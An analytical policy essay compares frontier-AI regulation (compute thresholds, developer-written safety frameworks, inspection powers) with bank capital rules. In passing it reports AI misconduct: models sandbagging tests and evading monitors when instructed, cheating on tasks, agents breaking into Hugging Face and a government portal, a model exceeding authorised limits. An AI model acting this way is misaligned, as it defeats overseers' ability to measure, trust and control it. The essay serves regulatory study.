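Compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it. The table shows what it would take to match the capability of a 10^25-operation model two years later, assuming that chip speed stays the same and each chip costs €3 an hour.

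| | At first | Two years later, threefold improvement a year | Two years later, sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Chips needed for 100 days | 2,900 | 320 | 80 |
| Cost of the chips | €21 million | €2.3 million | €0.6 million |

Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. In 2024, researchers working with Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95 per cent confidence interval was five to 14 months. This is equivalent to efficiency improving by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

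The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 training operations, which is one of the criteria for treating a model as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). With sixfold improvement a year, a developer could match a 10^25-operation model using fewer than 10^23 operations after about two years and seven months. With threefold improvement, it would take a little over four years.

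Developers can also make a system more capable by spending more compute when people use it, and none of these thresholds counts that compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it reasoned for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who likened the reasoning approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Brown was describing his own company's method, and the claim is unlikely to hold for most tasks, but even a small fraction of that gain would matter more than a year or two of ordinary progress.

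Epoch AI found in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model. If so, a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have ranked the less capable model higher.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI adopted these methods to avoid regulation. The governor of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold, in the month OpenAI released o1, so the state had no such law to avoid. Training compute became a worse guide to capability because other methods worked, so this was not a case of Goodhart's law.

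Fixed risk weights for bank capital did well in Aikman and colleagues' simulations partly because default rates rise and fall around a long-run average, so a weight that is wrong this year may be about right over a decade. Fixed compute thresholds lack this advantage. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold gets further from that capability every year.

### Moving the threshold

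A regulator can update the threshold, but whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. To catch every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the regulator has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Singling out the most advanced developers requires raising it as they use more compute. The European Commission describes updates as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models, which implies raising the threshold. California's legislators also wanted to cover the frontier without burdening smaller companies, though they acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

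Lowering the threshold soon makes it hard to check. The 80 chips in the last column of the table draw about 120 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary commercial buildings, and many companies and universities could buy or rent them. Raising it instead keeps it easy to check, but exempts models as capable as the ones that once worried legislators.

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act under the existing law. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature, and from January 2027 it must consider every year whether to do so. The department has to take into account how simple a definition is to apply, whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether anyone else can verify this. These criteria can conflict with accuracy. A definition based on tests of what a model can do might track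 risk more closely, but a developer could not apply it before training and an outsider would struggle to check it.

Another reason not to base coverage on dangerous capabilities, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that developers would have an incentive not to look for them. Leitner and Yilmaz's bank responds to a similar incentive when it builds only a crude model because its regulator would see a detailed one. A compute threshold avoids this problem because investigating a model thoroughly doesn't add to its training compute.

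### Covering the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base coverage on the company rather than on any one model. In their sample wording, a law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a law could use spending on compute instead.

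They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their methods. It would also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A developer might also combine several models, each below the threshold, into a system more dangerous than any one of them.

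Another advantage of regulating the company is that nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models and connect them to new tools, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to specify which changes count. A law that covers the company can require regular reports on any major new capability the company has found, and additional reports between those when it makes a decision likely to produce one.

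A developer could try to evade a spending trigger by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, including in banking. They also think an attempt to split up a frontier company would be easy to notice because there are so few of them. The state laws similarly add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

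Spending is less clear-cut at a company that does many things. Suppose a technology company spends $1.3 billion a year on data centres that serve both research and customers, and has no other AI research costs. The law applies if the company attributes 80 per cent of that spending to research, or $1.04 billion, but not if it attributes 70 per cent, or $910 million. The company makes that allocation itself, so the rule doesn't fully avoid the difficulty of checking a firm's own estimates. As with compute, this matters only for companies close to the threshold.

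A more serious weakness is that a spending trigger misses cheaper models that catch up. The developer that spends €0.6 million to match an older frontier model is far below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies, and that they have no very good answer for that case. They think strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure resilient to attack. They still think the most advanced developers would need their own rules.

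They also consider a compromise in which a model's compute triggers duties that cover the whole company. The state laws come close to this. A developer falls under the law if it trains a single model with more than 10^26 operations, and if its revenue is high enough, its framework must also cover matters such as internal governance and the security of model weights. This keeps the easily checked trigger and widens the duties, but a company that relies on many smaller models can still avoid them.

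### Basel as an argument against flat rules

Basel I can be read as a warning that flat rules are too simple to control risk. It required banks to hold the same proportion of capital against every company loan, and they responded by selling safe loans and keeping risky ones. A compute threshold is even cruder, because it gives the same legal status to a model that can operate computers without supervision and one that only translates documents, if both count as general-purpose and took the same compute to train.

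That criticism is fair, but it supports finer rules more than it supports letting developers write the rules. A regulator could add thresholds at 10^27 and 10^28 operations, with stricter duties at each. Regulatory risk shifting is also likely to be weaker in AI at present. Banks that shifted risk under Basel I earned more interest, whereas a developer that stays below a compute threshold mainly avoids paperwork and gives up whatever the extra training would have achieved.

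Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, draws a different lesson from banking, that "fixed thresholds invite strategic behaviour". Under the Basel I rule on promises to lend, for example, a bank could avoid the charge by promising the money for twelve months instead of thirteen. Mehta would tighten requirements when capabilities across the industry are advancing quickly and relax them when progress slows. Mehta argues that developers would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold, but the paper gives no examples of AI developers timing releases around a fixed one. A moving threshold would also make it harder for honest developers to plan, one of the problems California's definitions are supposed to avoid.

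Mehta's requirements would depend partly on a score called effective compute-at-risk:

score = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A measures how autonomously the model can act relative to the most autonomous systems, and R measures how widely people use it relative to the most widely used systems. Both range from 0 to 1. A model with C of 10^26, A of 0.8 and R of 0.5 scores 4 × 10^25. If the developer can justify an A of 0.5 instead, the score falls by more than a third.

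Because the scale is relative, a model's score can fall even though the model is as dangerous as before. If a rival's system becomes twice as widely used as the previous leader, the first model's R falls to 0.25 and its score halves.

The score distinguishes between models that a compute threshold treats alike, but developers can understate it. Mehta calls gaming of such metrics the most structurally important way the scheme could fail, and compares it to banks choosing favourable assumptions. The proposed remedies include standard tables for assigning A and R, publication of the developer's score alongside the standard one, and audits with penalties for misreporting. Mehta compares the standard tables to Basel III's output floor. With these tables, the scheme would rely on numbers that the regulator fixes in advance, although it is meant to improve on fixed thresholds.

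Mehta also recognises that the comparison with banks has limits. AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, no market continuously reprices a developer's risk, and AI progress takes weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but no equivalent exists for a dangerous AI system that has already spread. Errors are therefore more harmful, whether a coarse threshold misses a dangerous model or a detailed score rates one as safe.

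## AI safety standards that developers calibrate themselves

A bank that uses its own models estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, and the Basel Committee's formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement. An AI developer with a frontier safety framework estimates how dangerous its model could be, but it also decides which abilities count as dangerous, how to test for them, and what precautions to take if the tests find them.

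OpenAI has published a framework of this kind. In 2026 it applied the framework to Astra, its first model to reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks.

### From threshold to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI chose these areas by its own criteria, which require the harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

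In each area, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many". A bank has less freedom when it estimates a probability of default (PD), because the Basel rules define default and loan records show when it occurs.

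OpenAI then runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score indicating that a model may have reached a threshold, but the framework does not list these scores. Suppose a developer sets the mark at 12 correct answers out of 20, and its model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem. The model will fall short in about 40 per cent of runs. If the developer ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below the mark about 79 per cent of the time.

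Tests also understate a model's ability if the testers use it badly. OpenAI therefore commits to testing with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because outsiders may later find ways to get more out of the model. This resembles the margin that careful banks add to an estimated probability of default. But OpenAI decides how much effort is enough, and more effort can change the result considerably. For example, a model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

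A group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has reached the threshold. It makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine the decision. It can ask for slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. If every score is below its mark, the group may take no further action.

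Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI chooses the safeguards, how to measure each one and how effective each must be. The advisory group then judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic Zach Stein-Perlman writes that the 2025 version is structured more sensibly than the previous one. But he objects that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so OpenAI commits to little.

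OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The board can reverse that decision. The same leaders who make the decision appoint the group's members, for a year at a time.

| Decision | OpenAI's framework | Internal ratings-based approach (IRB) |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers count | OpenAI | Basel Committee |
| What to estimate | OpenAI | Basel Committee |
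| How to estimate it | OpenAI | Bank, with a supervisor's approval |
| The estimate itself | OpenAI's advisory group | Bank |
| What the estimate requires | OpenAI | Basel Committee's formula |
| Final approval | OpenAI's chief executive, subject to its board | Supervisor |

Besides lowering its estimate, as an IRB bank can, a developer can redefine the threshold, replace the test or accept a weaker safeguard.

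In one respect, outsiders could check a capability rating more easily than a probability of default (PD), because anyone with access to the model can repeat a test at any time. It is much harder to check whether safeguards are sufficient, because there is no record of AI disasters on this scale to check against. Behn and colleagues suggested that some German banks preferred to understate loss given default because it was harder to check than PD. If AI developers respond in the same way, they will rate their models' abilities fairly honestly and overrate their safeguards.

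### One model, several scores

Even an honest developer can get very different results from the same model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, METR estimated the horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

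If a framework required stronger safeguards above a horizon of 40 hours, the developer could place this model above or below that threshold by choosing how to count cheated tasks, without misreporting any attempt. Counting a cheated task as a failure makes sense for measuring whether the model can do the work. But an ability to cheat may itself be dangerous, so a low score could understate the risk.

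The software around a model can matter just as much. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for Astra on a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software that does not favour any developer, and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

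The lower score is better for comparing developers. The higher score is closer to what OpenAI's framework requires, under which testers are supposed to use the best supporting software available. Developers usually want to advertise a high score on ARC Prize's puzzles, which are not a safety test. On a test that triggered expensive safeguards, they would have a reason to prefer the lower score.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide safety thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

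Perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into pieces, even though it seems objective. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. If the first divides it into four pieces, its perplexity is the fourth root of 4,096, which is 8. If the second divides it into six, its perplexity is the sixth root, which is 4. The second model's lower score makes it appear twice as good, although both predicted the sentence equally well.

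Developers could agree to measure perplexity per character, which would remove this difference but leave others. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

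A model may also influence its own score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without detection when testers instructed it to, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. A developer could therefore report a rating that is too low without knowing it. These results are not evidence that Astra hid its abilities on its own initiative, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The framework's remedy is to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound for the model's ability, either of which requires another estimate from OpenAI.

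### When the law enforces the developer's own text

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

These rules widened the range of harms OpenAI covers. Its own framework focuses on harm to thousands of people, while the legal one includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the legal framework but would not be severe harm under OpenAI's own.

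The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It now describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has published no risk tiers for it. A legislature can therefore list a risk in law and still let the developer decide how much of it is acceptable.

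For cyberattacks, the legal framework has three tiers, and the upper two closely follow OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI judges which tier a model has reached and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and records its reasons.

OpenAI also controls changes to the framework. Its senior staff can propose changes, and its legal department oversees them. Material changes go to two company boards for oversight, and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days. The process does not require a regulator's approval. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code, it writes its own plan to fix this.

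Some violations would still be easy to prove. If OpenAI released a model without running the automated tests, the missing results would be strong evidence. But if it ran them and judged that the model fell just short of the top tier, a regulator would have to prove that the judgement was unreasonable or dishonest. Proving that a bank understated its probabilities of default is similarly difficult, but a bank regulator at least has an agreed formula and a record of defaults.

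The penalties are also small compared with the cost of some safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. If a developer promised such monitoring and spent $500 million a year on running the models, dropping the monitoring would save it $100 million a year. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even if detection were certain, the state would have to prove about a hundred violations to cancel out a year's savings. Bad publicity and lost customers would probably deter the developer more than the fine.

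Publishing a safety standard makes it possible to put pressure on the developer, because employees, rivals and journalists can compare its conduct with the text. If the developer weakens the standard, it has to do so publicly.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI has made several decisions that a company trying to understate danger would not have made. According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, the company was planning by December 2025 as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has sometimes assumed, without direct evidence, that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

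OpenAI did this again on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data.

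OpenAI responded to that concern by building a new test, rather than using it as an excuse to discount the score. The test used 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than Sol and, while doing so, found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also turned an ordinary user's account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September.

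In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but the incident and the early evidence about Astra led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and to delay its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

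In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back and describes a safety review that models must now pass before each new stage of development and release.

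A bank never lowers its capital requirement by overstating its risk, but an AI developer can benefit from a high capability rating because customers pay for capable models. Astra's Critical rating is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than a high probability-of-default estimate from a bank would be. The delays are better evidence, since they slowed OpenAI down and probably reduced its revenue. But they came in the months after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to look careful.

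It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it specifies safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

This was consistent with the text if those controls were the missing standard, or if the duty to halt begins only with a definite Critical rating. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had written the standard down. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework, and on 1 September it applied the same definition of Critical as in 2025. OpenAI can largely decide for itself what its framework means, whereas a bank could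 not settle a disagreement with its supervisor about the meaning of a capital rule.

In the same announcement, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. One of its reasons was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Whether 91.5 per cent is enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the model would withstand ten attempts only about 41 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose difficult requests for these tests and adds other defences, such as software that blocks suspicious requests, so the real risk should be lower. But the framework does not specify how many attempts a model has to withstand.

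The comparison with Sol may also make Astra look better than it is. In a similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models wrote the requests to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do worse. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the requests from an attacker it had not used in training.

OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warning that finding no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. For example, if a model misbehaved once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks would show no failures about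 90 per cent of the time.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Developers can also change what they have promised to do about a dangerous model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

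OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's exception depends instead on its own position in the race. Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore have different obligations, and a developer's obligations could change even if its model does not.

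A reasonable argument for such exceptions is that the world may be no safer if a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead. But each developer judges whether its own exception applies, and the promise is weakest when competition puts the most pressure on the developer to break it. The Basel accords deal with a similar problem by applying common minimum standards to competing banks, so a bank cannot lower its capital requirement on the grounds that a rival has less capital.

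OpenAI now wants common standards for much the same reason. According to InfoCom, OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

A developer that drops a pledge may still slow down. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. But outsiders can rely less on a voluntary delay than on a promise, because they cannot tell in advance when the next delay will come.

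### The case for leaving detail to developers

Schuett and colleagues give the best argument for letting developers fill in the details of safety rules. The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are new. Regulators have limited expertise and information, so a detailed rule may require the wrong precaution or soon become outdated. It may also encourage developers to tick boxes instead of thinking about risk. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" costs more to enforce, but developers can keep changing how they meet it.

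The ExploitBench results support this argument. If a law had named that benchmark as the official test of cyber capability, Astra's perfect score would have left the regulator unable to tell how far the model's abilities exceeded the test. Training might also have exposed the model to some of the answers. OpenAI had a replacement ready by the start of September, while a legislature might have taken a year to amend the law.

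A rule that prescribes a safety technique could fail in a similar way. One example rule in Schuett and colleagues would require developers to train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. A developer could comply fully and still have a model that evades its monitors. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disconnected its training systems from the live internet, which a rule about human feedback would not have required.

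Schuett and colleagues attach conditions to this. They want close oversight by regulators and third parties, and they want governments to build expertise urgently and the rules to become more specific as knowledge improves. They also think some requirements could be specific from the start. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

One of those assumptions is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, because finding a fault in a plan is often easier than writing the plan. But German bank supervisors had to approve each model and still missed widespread under-reporting, even though they had decades of experience with bank lending. AI regulators are only starting to learn about frontier models.

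Under the state laws, developers already have the discretion that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but little of the close oversight that is supposed to accompany it. Only Illinois will require independent audits, and not until 2028.

Expertise also justifies letting developers design tests more than it justifies letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's staff probably know better than any legislator how to find out whether a model can break into a browser, but that does not make them better at deciding how much risk the public should accept, especially when their employer profits from the release. OpenAI partly agrees. According to InfoCom, it thinks society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A regulator could therefore let developers design the tests, but fix the consequences of each result and require approval before a developer changes those consequences.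 This would be closer to IRB, in which banks make the estimates but cannot rewrite the formula.

### What a study of under-reporting would need

OpenAI's reports and the METR and ARC Prize results show that developers have room to understate danger, and that OpenAI sometimes rated danger highly to its own disadvantage. They do not measure under-reporting as Behn and colleagues did for German banks, so they do not show how often developers understate danger, or whether their ratings are too low or too high on average.

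To match the German study's paired estimates, researchers would need a developer and an outside tester to rate the same AI model. The developer would have to pay for safeguards if the rating was high, while the tester would have no stake in the result. Both would need to use the same version of the model, with similar supporting software and similar effort. Otherwise, the difference between their ratings might only reflect choices like those that raised Astra's puzzle score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.

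Researchers could also look for patterns that are hard to explain by honest error. For example, scores might cluster just below the thresholds that trigger safeguards, or developers might report lower danger when a rival was about to release a competing model. The second pattern would resemble the finding that banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. To check for clustering, researchers would need the thresholds and the results of every test run, including results the developer chose not to publish.

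The small number of frontier models would still make it hard to distinguish bias from chance. The German study had about 50,800 paired records. Suppose researchers had pairs of ratings for only ten AI models. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, the developer's rating would be lower than the outsider's for at least eight of the ten about 5 per cent of the time, and for at least seven about 17 per cent of the time.

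## What it would take to verify detailed AI standards

Bank supervisors can eventually find out whether a reported probability of default (PD) was right, because loans default fairly often. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 1 per cent on 5,000 loans that default independently. About 50 loans will default in a year if the bank is right, and about 100 if the true rate is 2 per cent. A supervisor who takes 75 or more defaults as a sign of the higher rate will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, whichever rate is true. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, so the supervisor may need many years of data.

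AI regulators have no such record, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that frontier safety frameworks describe. Suppose a regulator watches six developers for five years, or 30 developer-years. If each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that none happens is 97 per cent. If the yearly risk is 1 in 100, the chance is still 74 per cent. A regulator who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would, after 30 developer-years without a catastrophe, put the probability of the lower risk at only 57 per cent.

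Ruling out the higher risk with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years for six developers. The models would change so much in that time that the early years would be poor evidence about the later ones.

Banking has a milder version of this problem. Nobody can directly check what the internal ratings-based (IRB) formula assumes about a very bad year, but the Basel Committee wrote that assumption, and the probability of default (PD) that the bank supplies concerns ordinary defaults. An AI developer that judges its safeguards sufficient, by contrast, makes a claim about the rare event itself.

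### Incidents, near misses and tests

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they could provide some of the missing data. In a near miss, an agent might break out of its test environment but do little damage before someone stops it. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, 30 developer-years would produce about 3 near misses at the lower risk and 30 at the higher one, making the two risks easy to tell apart.

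Nobody knows the real ratio, however, and regulators would see only the near misses that developers notice and report. If the safer developers report 90 per cent of theirs and the more dangerous ones report 10 per cent, both groups will report about three. Developers can also be slow to notice. OpenAI learned only in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June. A 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't help during the weeks before the developer finds out.

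California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the state can substantiate that count, it is much more informative than a record of zero catastrophes. But without a comparable count for other developers, it could mean either that OpenAI's agents are unusually dangerous or that more of their misbehaviour has come to light. Fining developers for every incident would give them a reason to stop looking for incidents, so it would be better to reserve the heaviest penalties for hiding them.

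Outsiders can generate their own data by testing a model repeatedly. If a model completes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar tasks. But it is difficult to decide which tasks count as similar. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more when testers evaluate a system rather than a single model, and more still when they evaluate several agents working together.

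Failures too rare for a test to catch can still matter when people use a model heavily. If a model attacks an outside system once in 100,000 tasks, there is a 97 per cent chance that a test of 3,000 tasks will reveal no attack. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it will attack about ten times a day.

### Three claims a regulator might check

Some claims by developers are much easier to check than others. The table shows separately how hard it is to find out that a claim is false and how hard it is to prove it true.

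| Developer's claim | Finding out that it is false | Proving it |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained this model with less than 10^26 operations" | Moderate: compare chips, electricity and computing records | Cheap with complete records, unless the total is close to the threshold |
| "We followed our framework" | Expensive: read internal records and interview staff | Cheap for a skipped test, very hard for a bad judgement |
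| "Our model cannot do this" | Expensive: find a way to make the model do it | Cheap once a demonstration works repeatedly |

An investigator cannot settle a close case about compute if the developer has deleted its computing logs. A law could require developers to keep the logs for several years. This would cost them little, and an investigator could easily prove that logs were missing.

Investigating what happened inside a developer is slow even when the developer cooperates. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there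 was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Checking a year's compliance with a framework would involve many more decisions than investigating this single incident, and an inspector who found a questionable decision would still have to show that it broke the framework.

A single successful attempt disproves a developer's claim that its model lacks a capability, but no number of failed attempts can prove the claim. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in one attempt out of 200. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who makes 1,000 is almost certain to succeed at least once. A regulator who then reproduces the attack has proved that the developer was wrong. Proving that the developer was dishonest or careless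 would take further evidence, such as internal test results that it left out of its report.

A law can reduce these costs by requiring developers to prove what only they can easily prove. For example, the law could treat a model as dangerous until the developer has shown an outside tester specified evidence that it is not. It would still be hard to prove that a danger is absent, but doubt would then count against release rather than for it.

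### Who can inspect a developer

As of December 2026, the arrangements for checking developers differ greatly in legal force.

| Arrangement | Start | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | No, it can be fined |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Yes |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | October and November 2026 | Yes, except where it has signed a contract |
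| Annual audits in Illinois | January 2028 | No |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts, and examine the model itself, including its source code. It can order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine developers, including for giving false information or refusing access, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

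Fines of that size can deter a developer from breaking the rules. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. If dropping some of its monitoring would save it €100 million, the fine is enough to deter it when the chance that the Commission detects and proves the violation is slightly more than one in six. California's fines are too small to do the same. But the Commission still has to find the violation, and it needs staff who understand frontier models as well as the developers do.

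Illinois will require audits, but they are more than a year away. A state registry of auditors, such as California's, can help the public see who offers audits, but California's frontier AI law does not require developers to be audited.

The White House accord has the least force. Its signatories agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Reuters notes that the one-page document did not explain how the reviews should work. A company could therefore satisfy it with only a brief review.

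### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. That would make it much easier to find out whether a developer had followed its framework.

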